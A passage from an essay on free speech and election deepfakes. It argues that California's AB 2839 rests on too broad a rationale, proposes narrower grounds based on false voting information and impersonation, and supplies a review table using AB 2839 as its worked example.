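2. Fey's impression of Palin may mislead voters.
3. So governments should forbid Fey's impression.

Hardly anyone would accept this. The principle would also forbid most campaign speeches, because politicians often exaggerate their own records and misdescribe their opponents'.

The Supreme Court considered ordinary lies in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. Congress had made that lie a crime, but the Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the idea that the First Amendment never protects false statements. He warned that upholding the law would let the government list subjects on which it could punish falsehoods, a power with "no clear limiting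 principle". The other two justices in the majority thought a narrower law might be constitutional. In 2013 Congress passed one, which covers people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

Defenders of AB 2839 can reply that a deepfake looks like a recording, and that people rightly trust recordings more than speeches. This is true and relevant to the harm, but a rule based on deception should treat flattering and damaging fakes alike. Mendez pointed out that AB 2839 did not punish fakes that helped a candidate, yet a campaign could mislead voters just as badly with a fake video of its candidate rescuing a drowning child.

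The phrase "may mislead" also sets no minimum level of harm. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, examined 112 false or misleading items that a British fact-checking charity had investigated and linked, at least possibly, to AI. They judged that 66 had very little or no potential to cause specific harm, often because too few people believed them or the subject hardly mattered. The other 46 had substantive potential for harm. Fact-checkers chose the items, so these proportions may not hold for AI falsehoods in general. The findings still give legislators a good reason to ask what a false belief would lead voters to do.

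### Two narrower reasons

The best replacement is a principle about the act of voting, because someone given a false polling date can lose the chance to vote. The principle might be that nobody should knowingly give voters false information about when, where or how to vote in order to stop them from voting.

This principle would not restrict Fey's sketch, *Rodham* or a dishonest speech about taxes. A comedy could show a character turning up to vote on the wrong day, because its writers are not trying to stop anyone from voting. A volunteer who accidentally misprints the date on a leaflet would not break the rule either. If someone knowingly sends a false date through an encrypted service, only the sender breaks the rule. The Supreme Court said in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements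 and procedures. Mendez likewise suggested that California could limit its law to false statements about matters such as the time and place of voting. The rule need not mention AI, since a printed leaflet with the wrong date does the same damage.

Another possible reason is impersonation. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. The principle would be that nobody should impersonate a candidate to give voters a false belief about what the candidate said or did. A human mimic who made the same calls would also violate this principle, and its supporters should accept that. Fey would not violate it, and neither would Kohls if his label was sincere.

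This principle comes closer to covering ordinary political lying. A candidate who invents a quotation from her opponent also wants voters to believe something false about him. The defender can reply that the opponent's denial is less convincing when voters have heard what sounds like his own voice. That is plausible for a good fake, but its importance depends on how often voters believe such fakes and how quickly others expose them. Intent is also hard to prove. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

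An AI company can apply the impersonation principle without waiting for a law. It could refuse to imitate a candidate's voice for an unlabelled phone call but help a satirist whose audience will know the voice is fake.

Legislators seem to be moving towards narrower reasons for restricting content. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* finds that earlier laws around the world relied heavily on broad bans on "false information", while newer ones increasingly target specific harms such as election interference and non-consensual intimate images. But AB 2839 specifically targeted election deepfakes and was still too broad.

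Whether a law is in force does not show whether its rationale passes the test. In February 2026 a federal appeals court let Minnesota keep enforcing its ban on election deepfakes. The challenger had waited sixteen months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The same court later suspended the state's nudification law, which has the stronger rationale of the two. It has not ruled on either rationale.

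### Verdicts and a written record

A reviewer can reach one of four verdicts:

- **Keep the rationale.** It survives the comparisons and fits the rule, as with the ban on publishing realistic sexual deepfakes.
- **Narrow the rule.** The reason is sound but the rule goes further than the reason does, as with the 48-hour removal duty.
- **Replace the reason.** The stated reason fails but another one supports the restriction. A ban on deepfakes that give a false voting date should rest on the lost vote, because "it may mislead voters" would also condemn satire.
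- **Drop the restriction.** No available reason supports it in anything like its present form. AB 2839's ban on fakes that might harm a candidate's chances belongs here, and California could start again with a law on voting procedures.

One restriction may need several verdicts, so the reviewer should complete a separate, dated record for each reason. The table can serve as a blank form, with AB 2839 as an example.

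| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The exact rule, its date and who imposes it | AB 2839, a California law of 2024 against realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate |
| Reason | The general principle, without mentioning AI | Governments should forbid anything that may mislead voters |
| Evidence | What harm has occurred, and how often | The false Biden calls; little evidence of how many votes such fakes change |
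| Comparison practice | A practice that the rule's defenders want to protect | Political impressions on television |
| Parallel conclusion | What the reason implies for that practice | Governments should forbid Fey's impression of Palin |
| Proposed difference | Whether it is true, bears on the harm and is applied consistently | Fakes look like recordings: true and relevant, but the law ignores flattering ones |
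| Cost | What honest people lose | Satirists must add a label that can fill the screen |
| Verdict | One of the four, with the reason for it | Drop the restriction, because its reason would condemn satire and the rule doesn't follow the proposed difference |
| What would change it | Evidence or new wording that would justify another look | A new bill limited to false voting information or deliberate impersonation |
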